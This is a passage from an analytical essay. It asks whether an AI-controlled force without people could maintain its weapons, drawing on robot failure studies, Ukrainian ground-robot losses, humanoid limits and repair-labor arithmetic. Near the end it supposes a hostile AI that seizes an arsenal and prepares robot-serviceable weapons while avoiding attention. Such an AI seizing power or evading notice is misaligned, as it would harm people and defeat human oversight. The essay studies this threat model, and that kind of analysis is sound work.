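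A force could also stockpile drones. At 80 a day, a year's supply is 29,200 FPV drones, which would cost about $13 million with batteries at the prices above. If 1% of the stored drones developed a fault each month, buying an eighth more at the start would cover a year's faults without any repairs. Lithium-ion cells keep for years if they are stored cool and about half charged. Single-use drones therefore suit a force without technicians better than fighters or ships do, at least until the stock runs out.

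Such a stock would still need something to charge and fit the battery packs, arm the drones and carry them to where they take off. A force could avoid most of this work by storing its drones charged and armed in launch containers, but fully charged cells age faster, and one battery fire could destroy a whole container. Radios are the least durable part of the stock. If the drones needed a radio link and each frequency worked for three months, the force could fly about 7,300 of the 29,200 before the rest needed new transmitters.

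## How long ground robots and humanoids run before they fail

A robot that carries supplies must make repeated round trips, so breakdowns matter more for it than for a single-use drone. Engineers began publishing systematic failure records for ground robots in the early 2000s, and the robots' reliability was poor.

### Field robots in the early 2000s

In *Reliability analysis of mobile robots*, Carlson and Murphy (2003) recorded the failures of 13 robots from three manufacturers over two years. The robots averaged eight hours between failures and were available less than half the time. In the robots used in the field, the vehicle itself caused 42% of failures and the control system caused 29%.

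A year later, *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) reported somewhat better figures. It covered 15 robots over three years and found an average of 24 hours between failures and an availability of 54%. If both figures count the same hours, each failure put a robot out of use for about 20 hours on average. At a constant failure rate and without repairs, half of a fleet of such robots would stop within 17 hours of operation. This is only a rough guide, because the times between failures varied so widely that the researchers warned against using their averages for prediction.

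*How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies of other military and search-and-rescue robots, including those that searched the ruins of the World Trade Center, and found that they did no better. The robots averaged 6 to 20 hours between failures. In one military test they failed 35 times in 32 days. The part that failed most often differed from study to study. In one, half the failures were in effectors, the parts that move the robot or handle objects, while in another the control system caused 54%. Many of the robots suited only a narrow set of conditions, and their radios had too little range.

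Most of these failures would have been far more serious without a person nearby. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) reports that, in one group of studies, technicians could fix on the spot two-thirds of the failures. In another study, 94% of failures stopped the robot's task until someone repaired it.

Early robots also needed a lot of work between failures. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) found that uncrewed ground and air systems needed many more technicians than crewed ones. *Planning to Fail*, a Carnegie Mellon University paper, describes teams of students or engineers tending a robot for days before a short demonstration.

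### More recent measurements

*ALFRED* (2026) describes a wheeled research robot with an arm that surveyed a forest every month for a year. The robot made 528 traversals over 29 working days and never missed a scheduled survey. Its builders were also refitting it for another study during that year, so the result shows that a robot can reliably complete a day's work when people look after it between outings, but not that it could run for a month untouched.

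Legged robots in forests have needed more frequent help. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) counted how often a safety operator had to take control. In most cases the operator drove the robot by hand for less than 20 seconds or less than five meters. These interventions were not breakdowns, but a robot stuck against a log is as useless as a broken one if nobody can drive it.

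*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports on 96 robots that carried out 9,834 trials indoors in one run. The run had 30 fault incidents, about one for every 330 trials, and 74 robots had none. This is a good record, but the run seems to have lasted only a day, and people were there to restart it.

Robots can show wear within a day, even when the work is light. The robot in *System Design for Maintaining Internal State Consistency in Long-Horizon Robotic Tabletop Games* (2026) played board games, and its hardware errors became noticeably more frequent after about 20,000 seconds (five and a half hours) of continuous operation. Of its 20 recorded failures, 11 were hardware failures that better AI would not have prevented, and the other nine were mistakes in perception or reasoning.

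### Ukraine's supply robots

The war in Ukraine is the largest test of ground robots so far. Most are low platforms on wheels or tracks that a soldier drives remotely by video link. They carry 200 to 700 kilograms, according to *Russia and Ukraine wage high-tech war in the 'death zone'* (Indyukhova, 2026). The Modern War Institute reports that Ukrainian companies delivered 15,000 ground robots in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024.

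Ukraine's ground robots carried out more than 50,000 supply and evacuation missions from January to early June 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robot Army Has Already Completed 50,000 Battlefield Missions This Year* (2026). Monthly missions rose from about 7,500 in January to over 14,000 in May, but the number of units using robots also nearly doubled, from 117 to 230, so the average unit still carried out a little over 60 missions a month. The monthly total reached 25,143 in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, and a record 31,398 in October, according to Farrell's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026).

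The Defense Ministry's October figure comes from a system that logs successful missions. Units earn points for these missions and can spend the points on equipment. The totals therefore show how widely Ukraine uses ground robots, but not how often the robots fail.

### Enemy fire and breakdowns

Units' own figures give a better idea of how long a robot lasts. In RBC-Ukraine's *Steel instead of soldiers* (2026), an officer of the 32nd Mechanized Brigade says the unit completed more than 500 missions and lost 38 robots, or about one for every 13 missions. In Mukhina's *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* (2026), a commander estimates that robots once lasted 12 to 15 missions but now last three or four near the city of Kupiansk. A commander quoted by NV (2026) says they last 15 to 20 missions in other areas.

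The last column of the table shows how many robots Ukraine would have lost in October if every mission had carried the same risk.

| Estimate | Missions per robot lost | Losses over 31,398 missions |
|---|---|---|
| 32nd Brigade, up to May 2026 | about 13 | about 2,400 |
| Near Kupiansk, August 2026 | 3 to 4 | 7,800 to 10,500 |
| Other areas, August 2026 | 15 to 20 | 1,600 to 2,100 |

Ukraine signed contracts for more than 22,000 robots between January and late July, or about 3,100 a month. If the makers delivered on time, that would be enough to replace losses at the 32nd Brigade's rate but not at the Kupiansk rate.

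Russian drones destroy most of Ukraine's ground robots, according to the Modern War Institute. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that mines and broken video links also stop many of them. In one rescue, the Russians destroyed six robots before a seventh brought back a soldier who had been trapped for 33 days.

A robot can survive a hit. Indyukhova watched a drone set fire to the cargo of a robot nicknamed Dream, but its commander expected mechanics to repair the robot. Counts of hits and losses can therefore differ widely. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, reports that Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 of the robots that year, while its General Staff's separate tally since 2022 is only 3,213.

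Breakdowns get less attention, but the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites a soldier whose unit used a single Termit robot for 18 trips in a month, totaling 88.5 hours on the move. A robot that averaged 24 hours between failures, as in the 2004 study, would have a 2.5% chance of running that long without failing. Either the Termit was much more reliable than the early robots or mechanics repaired it between trips, and probably both.

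The Termit's trips averaged about five hours, so a robot that lasts 13 missions runs for about 65 hours before the enemy destroys it. If it failed every 24 hours on average, it would break down two or three times in that period, and a unit without mechanics would lose most of its robots to breakdowns. Near Kupiansk, where a robot might run for only 15 to 20 hours, repairs would save far fewer robots.

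The enemy can also destroy a robot after it breaks down. Russian troops sometimes land a drone beside a stranded robot and wait for people to come for it, the 32nd Brigade's officer told RBC-Ukraine. The officer and two others once went to recover two stuck robots. One had wire tangled in a cracked track, and the other had an electronic fault. The team could not fix either, so they removed the cameras and a Starlink satellite terminal. They then missed their ride out and walked 15 kilometers under threat from Russian drones.

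### Operators and mechanics

The 32nd Brigade needs ten people to pilot five robots, because pilots must plan routes and take turns resting. That figure excludes the people who prepare the robots and load their software. One evacuation can last 15 to 20 hours, and an operator who also helps with preparation may go nearly two days with little sleep, according to Ukrinform's *Evacuation Under Fire*. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) concludes that remotely operated robots do not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs. Their main benefit is keeping operators alive when robots are destroyed.

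As with the Reaper, software could replace more of the pilots than of the mechanics. The founder of a Ukrainian school for robot operators says in LB.ua's *UGVs under the spotlight* (2026) that units need radio technicians, electronics engineers, mechanics and welders, among other trades. Ukrainian drone battalions have workshops of 10 to 12 soldiers, but these also maintain aerial drones, so we can't use their size to work out the number of mechanics per ground robot. The Modern War Institute considers ground robots harder to maintain than aerial drones because mud, rough terrain and mine blasts quickly wear out their tracks, motors and controls.

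Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defense minister, recalled that when early robots broke down, often nobody could repair them because there was no maintenance service and there were no spare parts. A battalion officer told LB.ua that only about ten of roughly 100 brigades make the best use of their robots, and that those brigades have well-established workshops.

### Forty-five days at the front

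In 2025 a Ukrainian robot with a heavy machine gun reportedly held a front-line position for 45 days with no soldiers beside it. Operators in the Third Army Corps drove the robot, a tracked Droid TW 12.7, from a shelter. It stopped every Russian attempt to break through, according to ArmyInform's *Our terminator* (2025), which relies on the unit's own account.

Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026) reports that a crew serviced and reloaded the robot every 48 hours during its 45-day run. Charter97 (2026), citing a Business Insider interview with the unit's commander, says the crew waited about four kilometers from the front. Each service took four hours at first, then two after the unit bought extra batteries. This kept the robot away from its post 8% of the time at first and 4% later, not counting the drive.

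The mission is still respectable evidence of reliability. A machine that averaged 15 days between disabling failures would have a 5% chance of running for 45 days without one. If the Droid had none, its average was probably longer than 15 days, at least with a crew inspecting it every two days. But the unit had reason to publicize its best result, and a robot that broke down in its first week would have attracted little attention.

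Its hours on duty are also a poor measure of wear, because a parked robot strains its motors much less than one hauling cargo. The mission was a weak test of survivability too. The unit says the Russians never hit or detected the robot, according to Particle.news' *Ukraine Says Unmanned Gun Vehicle Held Front for 45 Days*.

The unit estimated that the robot replaced three to six soldiers at the front. It still needed an operator about ten kilometers away and drone crews to watch the area and report targets, according to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). Covering the post day and night in eight-hour shifts would take three operators, in addition to the drone crews and the service crew. AI might take over the watching and driving, but a person or another machine would still have to change the batteries, load the ammunition and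 maintain the gun about 22 times in 45 days.

### One supplier or many

Ukrainian units use around 200 models of ground robot, soldiers said in Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* (2026). One officer said that a unit buying from only one or two makers can lose its supply if a Russian missile hits a factory or parts fail to arrive from China. Buying from many makers spreads this risk but creates what the officer called "logistical hell", with incompatible parts and a need for rare specialists who understand a dozen systems.

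By the earlier spare-parts arithmetic, a fleet with ten spares and an average of six parts under repair has a 96% chance that no machine is waiting for a part. If the same demand is split evenly among ten incompatible models with one spare each, the chance falls to 27%. However, a unit that buys equally from ten suppliers loses only a tenth of its new robots if one stops delivering. That protection is weaker if the suppliers all depend on the same Chinese motors.

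As a compromise, the 93rd Brigade limits itself to ten models, relies mainly on two, and fits its own control board to all of them. Common parts let a unit change suppliers without retraining all its technicians. Bidochko is more optimistic about the whole army, and writes that common standards let more than 200 makers supply what increasingly works as a single fleet. Soldiers' complaints suggest that this is truer of software and data than of spare parts. One maker said units find it harder to buy an extra battery than a new robot, because the battery requires more permissions.

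### Humanoids and their motors

Humanoid robots are candidates for repair work because they could use tools and buildings made for people, but they are harder to keep running than tracked robots. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) lists batteries, heat, worn joints, fatigued cables and degraded seals among the limits on how long they can work.

Humanoids on sale in 2025 typically ran for about two to five hours on a charge. That year the Chinese company UBTech showed one that could change its own battery without human help, but replacing a worn-out motor is much harder.

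Motors often overheat before they wear out. A motor holding up a heavy load produces heat even when the arm is still, and a slim arm has little metal to absorb the heat and little surface to release it. In *RAIPAL* (2026), a study of a humanoid arm, the upper-arm motors could continuously give off 28 to 43 watts of heat without exceeding 80°C, while the forearm motors could give off only 17 to 19. At moderate loads the heat spreads into the rest of the arm, but at high loads it builds up faster than it can spread, so the arm can exert its full strength only briefly.

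In *Humanoid Hanoi* (2026), a humanoid stacked three boxes in five trials in a row, but motor heating forced a reset during the sixth. A person or software could have let the robot cool and tried again. Heat therefore reduces a humanoid's daily work more than it shortens the robot's life, unless the motors get hot enough to damage their insulation or magnets.

Falls can end a humanoid's working life much sooner. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes tests in which a life-size humanoid fell after slipping, tripping or losing power. Without protection, one or two falls cracked its structure, damaged circuit boards and jammed or broke motors. With soft padding, it took more than 30 falls in a row without visible damage. A robot that fell once a week might need major repairs within two weeks without padding, but could last more than 30 weeks with it.

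Published success rates may leave out the most dangerous tests. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) repeatedly tested a humanoid's ability to open doors, but not its ability to walk through them, because a failure could have damaged the robot beyond repair. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the number of successful trials of two other humanoid systems does not show how either would perform over a working shift.

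Factory work provides longer records. The American company Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had run for more than 1,250 hours, or about 125 ten-hour shifts, at a BMW plant in South Carolina, loading over 90,000 sheet-metal parts. The forearm hardware failed most often, because motors, wiring and electronics are packed into a small space that bends constantly. These are the company's own figures, and total hours do not give the average time between failures. They do show that humanoids can work indoors for months with engineers to repair them.

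### Why a fixed arm lasts longer

*The fake news about robots and their reliability* (Sickler, 2019) reports that makers of fixed industrial arms claim averages of 40,000 to 100,000 hours between failures. The lowest figure is more than four and a half years of nonstop work, and over 1,600 times the 24 hours that Carlson and colleagues measured for mobile robots in 2004. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since manufacturers' claims may count only failures of the arm. Sickler, who worked for an automation company, warned that the complete workcell, which includes grippers, sensors and conveyors, may be less reliable than its users want.

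Much of the difference in reliability between robot arms and humanoids comes from the number of joints. Suppose each joint averages 20,000 hours between failures and any failure stops the machine. An arm with six joints would average about 3,300 hours between failures, and a humanoid with 40, including those in its hands, would average 500. In practice, a humanoid could keep doing some jobs with a broken finger, but not with a broken knee.

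Weight also affects how long a robot runs before it fails. A fixed arm stands on a concrete floor and draws power from a cable, so its designers can use large gears and motors that run well below their limits and shed heat easily. A humanoid has to carry its own motors and batteries. If it takes two steps a second, its legs also absorb 7,200 impacts an hour.

The arm also works in easier surroundings. It repeats the same movements at a steady temperature, behind a fence, with little dust or water to get into its bearings. Technicians can grease its gears and replace its cables on a schedule, before they fail. A walking robot outdoors is exposed to mud, rain and frost, and on uneven ground each step loads its joints slightly differently. A robotic force could use fixed arms in its factories and workshops, but it would still need mobile machines to bring broken equipment in from the field.

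## Whether robots can do the repair work

A mobile robot that reaches a broken machine must then complete four steps to repair it: find the fault (diagnosis), open a way to the failed part (access), remove and replace the part (manipulation), and check that the machine works again (verification). Technicians do all four, but robots are much better at some than at others.

Suppose a robot succeeds at each of the first three steps 95% of the time. It then completes all three on 86% of jobs. If verification catches every failure and second attempts go as well as first ones, the robot fixes 98% of faults within two tries. Without verification, one machine in seven goes back into service still broken.

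### Finding the fault and checking the repair

Robots already do a good deal of inspection. Drones photograph the skins of airliners to find dents and lightning damage, though people usually set up the flight, confirm the damage and decide what to do about it. *The Last Technician*, a Maintworld article by the maintenance professor Diego Galar, describes robots that inspect industrial plants at night, in bad weather and in confined spaces, more often than people could. Galar considers the sensing problem largely solved. Interpretation is harder, because a robot needs explicit limits for what counts as worn or unacceptable, and technicians often rely on experience instead.

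Better AI should help with interpretation, since it can compare sensor readings with manuals and thousands of past repairs. But it may lack a limit that exists only in the manufacturer's files, such as how thin a corroded F-35 part can safely become, or it may have the wrong drawing. Galar warns that a robot relies on its digital model of the equipment, whereas a person may notice that something does not look right. This is a particular problem for old weapons, which may have decades of unrecorded modifications.

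A repair is easiest to verify when the repaired machine can report its own condition. After a robot replaces a network cable, software can detect within seconds whether data is flowing. If the fault was intermittent, for example because of dirt on the end of an optical fiber, software can monitor the link for days. A hydraulic fitting on a jet is harder to check because it may hold pressure on the ground and leak in flight. A failed repair can also destroy an aircraft, whereas in a data center it usually results in some lost computing time.

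### Repair robots in data centers

Data centers are a good place to try robotic repair. They have flat floors, steady temperatures and thousands of nearly identical machines, and their owners can afford to experiment. AI systems also run in data centers, so a force controlled by AI would have to keep some of them working.

Meta is testing robots that swap network cables, restart servers and reseat components (pull them out and push them back in to restore the connection). TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on WIRED's interviews with current and former Meta workers, reports that two robots with two arms each have been practicing cabling at a site in Iowa since June 2025. In August 2026, they were still slower than technicians and worked under supervision. One worker said that a successful cable-swapping system could remove up to 80% of the workload in some jobs.

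Some of the robots' other problems look easy to fix. Meta's inventory robots have grayscale cameras that cannot tell a green indicator light from a red one, and workers have to move some robots between buildings. Cabling is a more serious obstacle. Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots are not equipped for the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 AI systems. Helen Oleynikova, who runs another robotics company, told WIRED that the field had many pilot projects and demonstrations "but no provable working solution."

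To address the cable problem, Microsoft researchers built a robot with a narrow gripper that slides between optical cables, moves them gently apart and takes hold of a transceiver, the small plug-in unit that converts electrical signals to light. In a later test, Microsoft used two robot arms, one to clear cables away from a port and the other to insert a transceiver. The arms succeeded both in simulation and on real hardware, with cables arranged at random. The test covered reaching the port and handling the transceiver, so a person or another system would still have to find the faulty transceiver and bring a spare.

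Data Center Dynamics described two of Microsoft's maintenance robots as prototypes and reported Microsoft's argument that robots could make preventive maintenance practical. Technicians rarely touch data center hardware before it fails, because there is so much of it and disturbing one part can cause failures in others. A robot that could clean connectors without disturbing nearby parts could prevent some breakdowns.

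SoftBank is changing the equipment instead. In December 2025 it announced tests of "robot-friendly" server racks, and of robots that carry servers, at a new data center in Hokkaido, Japan (SoftBank, 2025). It planned to check whether the racks connect reliably and whether several robots can coordinate. Both SoftBank and Microsoft want data centers that maintain themselves, but in 2026 people still do nearly all the hands-on repair work.

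### Coatings and batteries

Robots have replaced more hand labor in aircraft coating than in most other aircraft maintenance. Some depots use robot arms with lasers to strip old paint, and Lockheed Martin uses robots to spray coatings on new F-35s. The job suits a robot because the aircraft stands still, its shape is known in advance and the tool barely touches it. People still move the aircraft into place, cover the parts the spray must not reach and deal with defects. Repairing a stealth coating at a squadron is different because mechanics must remove and restore a small patch around whichever panel they have opened.

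Changing a battery is the simplest useful repair a robot can make on itself. UBTech's Walker S2 humanoid walks up to a rack, pulls the spent battery from its back and slides in a charged one. UBTech says the swap takes about three minutes. If the robot runs for two hours on a charge, it can work about 98% of the time, compared with 57% if it had to stop for 90 minutes to recharge.

All four steps are easy here because the robot can measure its own charge, the battery is on the outside, it slides out in one direction, and the voltage shows whether the new one works. UBTech's engineers designed the system this way. People also built the rack, and someone must eventually replace its worn-out batteries. A robot with Walker S2's skill might have changed the batteries of the Ukrainian Droid that held a position for 45 days, if those batteries were designed for a robot to change, but servicing the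 Droid's machine gun would have been much harder.

### Robots that take parts from other robots

A robot made entirely of detachable modules could replace any of them in much the same way. Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues tested this idea in *Robot Metabolism* (2024) with motorized bars called Truss Links. Each bar weighs 280 grams, stretches from 28 to 43 centimeters and has magnetic connectors at its ends. Six bars crawled together and formed a pyramid with a triangular base. The pyramid then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick to move about two-thirds faster down a slope.

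In the experiment closest to repair, the pyramid replaced its walking stick. It attached itself to a spare bar and dropped the "dead" one, which rolled away down the slope. It then toppled twice to get into position, picked up the spare and crawled on. The exchange took about six minutes. The dead bar had only simulated a failure by running a programmed shutdown in which its motors pull in the magnets, so a bar with a jammed motor might have stayed attached.

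People did all of the diagnosis and most of the planning. An operator controlled every physical experiment from a keyboard, sometimes by starting a programmed sequence of movements. Researchers also adjusted the test course, and needed 37 attempts to work out how the bars could fold themselves into a pyramid. They ran 61 trials in which one robot helped others form a pyramid, and only three of the last ten succeeded. Random movements never produced a pyramid in 2,000 simulated runs of 20 minutes each, which suggests that the operator contributed a great deal.

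The experiment shows that robots can exchange modules without a workshop or help from another machine. People made the modules, which cost more than $200 each in materials, and nobody repaired the motors or batteries inside them. A weapon made of such bars would also be weak, because a magnet that releases easily cannot hold much weight. Wyder and colleagues found that structures with more than four connectors at one point were more likely to fail.

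### How much labor repair takes

Current demonstrations are a poor guide to what much better AI could do with similar hardware. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, examines that question in the fifth part of a 2026 series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Binder assumes that AI can do essentially any job a person can do remotely, which he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), and asks whether anyone would know what machines to build for the remaining physical work.

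Binder starts with US government tables that record what each industry buys from every other. From these Binder calculates what an economy would look like if it made only what it needed to grow, with robots and computer chips in place of workers. Most consumer goods and services disappear, leaving mainly construction, machinery, metals and other heavy industry. Binder then breaks the remaining occupations into tasks, using O*NET, an American database of what workers do in each job. Weighting each task by the number of people who perform it gives these shares:

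| Kind of task | Share of labor |
|---|---|
| Not needed, or possible for a remote worker | about 53% |
| Operating vehicles and other machines | 6% |
| Reading instruments, measuring and judging by eye | 8% |
| Moving around and working by hand | 33% |

Factory jobs account for half of manual work, outdoor jobs for 32%, and maintenance and repair jobs for the other 18%. Since manual work is a third of all labor, installation, maintenance and repair come to about 6% of the total. The categories are approximate because factory workers also fix machines, and some maintenance work is routine servicing that would be easy to automate.

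Maintenance probably takes a much larger share of labor in an armed force. Aircraft maintainers made up about a third of the people needed to run a Reaper patrol. Even where maintenance takes only a small share of labor, everything else can stop if nobody can do the maintenance, as the Afghan Air Force found.

### The case that robots could do most of it

Binder argues that AGI would remove the main difficulty of repair, which is working out what is wrong and what to do about it when no two cases are quite the same. An AI that could do all remote work would already be good at spatial reasoning, predicting how objects move and learning on the job. A person can usually learn to operate an unfamiliar machine within months, and Binder expects such an AI to do the same.

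To do repair work, a robot also needs a body that can reach the part and do the job. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, as evidence of what robot bodies can do. If a robot can load a dishwasher under human control, its body is capable of the task, whatever the limits of its software. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s and have built underwater structures with remotely controlled submersibles. Binder expects "somewhat-humanoid" robots to be able to do most installation and repair, since people designed existing equipment for human reach and hands.

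Teleoperation is good evidence that a robot's body can do a task at least once, but weaker evidence that it can do the task every day. The humanoid demonstrations that Binder cites are mostly light housework, with no power tools or heavy loads, and Binder acknowledges that choreographed videos reveal little about reliability. The overheating motors and damaging falls of current humanoids would matter more in a maintenance hangar than in a kitchen. Binder regards strength and durability as ordinary engineering problems and points to industrial arms that can lift 2,300 kilograms or work in the heat and dirt of a foundry. Those arms stand on fixed bases, so they show that strong, tough joints are possible but not that a walking robot could carry them.

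Binder also names three kinds of work that might resist automation:

- **Blind work by feel.** A mechanic may have to fit a connector behind a flange or turn a fastener deep inside a cabinet without seeing it. Most robot grippers have almost no sense of touch.
- **Floppy cables.** A cable takes a different shape each time it moves. Machines can cut, strip and splice wires, but people still put together nearly all wire harnesses, the bundles of wiring used in vehicles and aircraft.
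- **Cramped old equipment.** Its designers left room for a human arm, and a robot's arm may be too thick or bend in the wrong places.

Binder guesses that machines would fail at a few percent of all tasks if everyone tried to automate everything today. A growing economy would have plenty of time to automate the rest. If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder writes, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. A force with no people, or only a few unwilling ones, could not cover the remaining tasks this way.

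The analysis is stronger on what might be possible than on what is likely. Binder does not test repair tasks one by one, because each task varies too much from case to case. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, made a similar criticism of the whole series.

### The dispute over touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that today's humanoids will learn to use their hands as people do. His companies have built robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the PackBot, a ground robot that armies use. The skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. In one experiment he describes, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she dropped and fumbled matches and took about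 four times as long.

Companies such as Figure and Tesla train humanoids largely on videos of people working, which do not record what the hands feel. Brooks thinks more video will not make up for this. AI learned to recognize speech and images from huge amounts of data, but engineers had already spent decades learning how to record sound and pictures and which parts of them mattered. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch. Brooks also says no one has made a jointed robotic finger strong and durable enough for industrial work, and he expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

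Brooks has a commercial interest in the question because his current company builds wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment. But the lack of touch data is a real obstacle, and Brooks is right that folding a towel is poor evidence that a robot can start threading a bolt inside an engine bay.

Binder agrees that robot hands are worse than human ones but denies that most work needs human hands. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no touch sensors. A robot also doesn't need fingers to hold a screwdriver if the tool is mounted on its arm. A machine that starts screws can detect a crossed thread from the turning force, so it doesn't need a fingertip to feel it.

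The match experiment supports both of them. Numb fingers made the woman much slower, but she still lit the match. She could feel with the rest of her hand and sense the force in her muscles, so a robot with no sense of touch would be at a greater disadvantage. Amputees who use a cable-operated hook can also feel some of its grip through the cable. These cases suggest that a clever operator can do a lot with a crude hand and a little feedback, but they don't suggest that touch is unnecessary.

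Slowness alone might be acceptable. If a mechanic does six productive hours of work a day, a robot that took four times as long but worked around the clock would get as much done. But each repair would keep the weapon out of use for longer, and some jobs cannot be done slowly. Sealant, for example, may set before the robot has finished spreading it. Fumbling can also cause damage, since a screw dropped into an engine can destroy it.

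Galar gives a third view, that robots seldom do repairs because the equipment demands human intuition, not because the robots lack dexterity. Maintworld's practical rule is that a task people cannot do reliably by teleoperation will be impossible to automate safely. The rule may be too strict, since an AI might eventually control a robot better than a person with a headset can. But it suggests a better test than a staged video. A skilled mechanic could control a robot through 100 ordinary repairs on a fighter, and observers could record how many worked, how long they took and what broke.

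### Replacing modules instead of repairing them

A robot can avoid much of the difficult work by replacing a whole module and leaving the repair for later. Squadrons already handle parts such as the F-35's sensors this way, and data centers also swap whole modules. The robot only has to identify the failed module, not the failed chip inside it. A workshop can then repair the module on a bench, with good light, room on every side and fixed robot arms, which last much longer than humanoids.

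Replacing whole modules takes more spares than replacing only the failed parts. If a $5 seal fails inside a $20,000 pump, the force needs a spare pump at the front and a spare seal in the workshop, where the failed pump goes for repair. Without a workshop, the force throws away the whole pump.

Even a robot that could only swap modules would greatly extend the life of a force. In the earlier example of 100 machines with ten modules each, cannibalization kept half of them working for up to 347 days instead of 35, and took about ten hours of human labor a day. Robots would have to learn only ten kinds of swap to do this work. At a quarter of human speed, they would need about 42 hours a day, so three robots could do it if each worked 14 hours.

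Designers can make those swaps easier by putting the modules that fail most often on the outside, behind doors wide enough for a robot's arm. Guide pins can line up a module as it slides in, so the robot does not have to feel for the right position, and its electrical and fluid connections can join in the same movement. Large, matte markings help a camera identify each part, while shiny surfaces may make this harder. The module can also report its own faults. Galar calls this "legibility" and notes that an industry standard on maintainability, updated in 2025, does not address whether a person or a robot does the work.

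These changes help new equipment far more than existing weapons. The designers of today's fighters assumed that people would service them. Adding guide pins and new connectors would mean taking the aircraft apart, which requires the same skilled work that the changes are meant to avoid. Military needs can also conflict with easy access. A large door weakens a tank's armor, and every extra seam in a stealth aircraft's skin needs careful sealing to keep the aircraft hard to detect on radar.

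An AI system that seized an existing arsenal would therefore be left with weapons that are especially hard for robots to maintain. Cheap drones and ground robots would be more promising, because their makers can change a design within months. If the system had time to prepare before a conflict, it could also favor weapons that robots can service, although doing so might attract attention.

### The faults that remain

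A force with no people will eventually wear down if its robots can do most repairs but not all. Suppose it has 100 machines, each machine fails every 50 days on average, spare parts are always available, and robots can fix 90% of failures. A machine is lost for good the first time it has a failure that robots cannot fix, so it lasts for ten failures on average, or 500 days.

| Share of failures that robots can fix | Time until half the machines have stopped |
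|---|---|
| None | 35 days |
| 50% | 69 days |
| 80% | 173 days |
| 90% | 347 days |
| 97% | 3.2 years |
| 99% | 9.5 years |

Going from 90% to 99% adds about eight and a half years, while going from 0% to 90% adds less than one year. A force that only needed to last through a short war could manage with fairly poor repair robots, but one that had to hold power for decades would need robots that could fix almost everything, or factories to replace the machines the robots could not fix.

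Binder's guess of a few percent covers tasks across a whole economy, so it doesn't mean that robots could fix 97% of failures on a fighter. The difficult tasks may also cluster in certain machines. A tracked robot might have no faults that must be repaired by feel, while a jet engine might have many.

### Robots that repair robots

Repair robots also break down, and other robots must then repair them. Suppose a weapon needs M hours of robot labor for each hour it operates, and a repair robot needs r hours of repair for each hour it works. The M hours of work on the weapon create Mr hours of work on the robots. That work creates another Mr² hours, and so on:

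T = M + Mr + Mr² + … = M / (1 − r)

T is the total repair-robot time for each hour the weapon operates. If M is 5 and r is 0.2, the first four terms are 5, 1, 0.2 and 0.04, and the full sum is 6.25 hours. The sum is finite only if r is less than 1.

| r | Hours repairing the weapon | Hours repairing robots | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
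| 0.8 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 495 | 500 |

As r approaches 1, the total grows without limit. At r = 1, each hour of work creates another hour of repair, and no number of robots can keep up. Robots could put off their own maintenance during an emergency, but they would still need it afterward.

The value of r depends on how often the robots fail and how long they take to fix. The mobile robots that Carlson and colleagues studied in 2004 averaged 24 hours between failures and were out of use for about 20 hours each time. If all 20 hours had been repair work, r would have been 0.83 and the total 30 hours. Much of that time was probably waiting, so r was likely lower. A humanoid that averaged 500 hours between failures, took ten hours to repair and needed an hour of service every 50 hours would have an r of 0.04. The total would be 5.2 hours, so repairing the repair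 robots would add little work.

Slow robots make the problem much worse because they also take longer to repair each other. If M = 5 and r = 0.2 describe robots as fast as people, robots that take four times as long have an M of 20 and an r of 0.8. The total work per flight hour rises from 6.25 hours to 100, or 16 times as much. If the robots take five times as long, r reaches 1 and the system fails. If each robot worked 20 hours a day, 24 fighters flying four hours a day each would need 30 of the fast robots or 480 of the slow ones. Neither number includes robots that are out of use while others repair them.

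A large industrial economy could bear a heavy repair burden more easily than a squadron, which would have to work with the robots it had if it were cut off from that economy. At r = 0.9, the economy would need ten times as much robot labor as it would if robots never broke down. *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes a case in which robots cost ten times as much and replacing human labor takes ten times as much computing. In that case, the automated economy still doubles in about 2.1 years, compared with 1.2 years at normal costs.

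The formula covers labor but not parts. If 30 repair robots work a total of 600 hours a day and each fails every 500 hours on average, they fail 36 times a month. If each failure takes one new motor, battery or circuit board, the robots use 36 of these parts a month, on top of what the fighters need. When the spares run out, the robots can take parts from one another, but the number of working robots then falls even if they have plenty of time to make repairs.

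## The argument that a robotic force could not sustain itself

Several writers have argued that a hostile AI system would fail because its machines would stop working before its hold on power was secure. The full argument has four premises and a conclusion:

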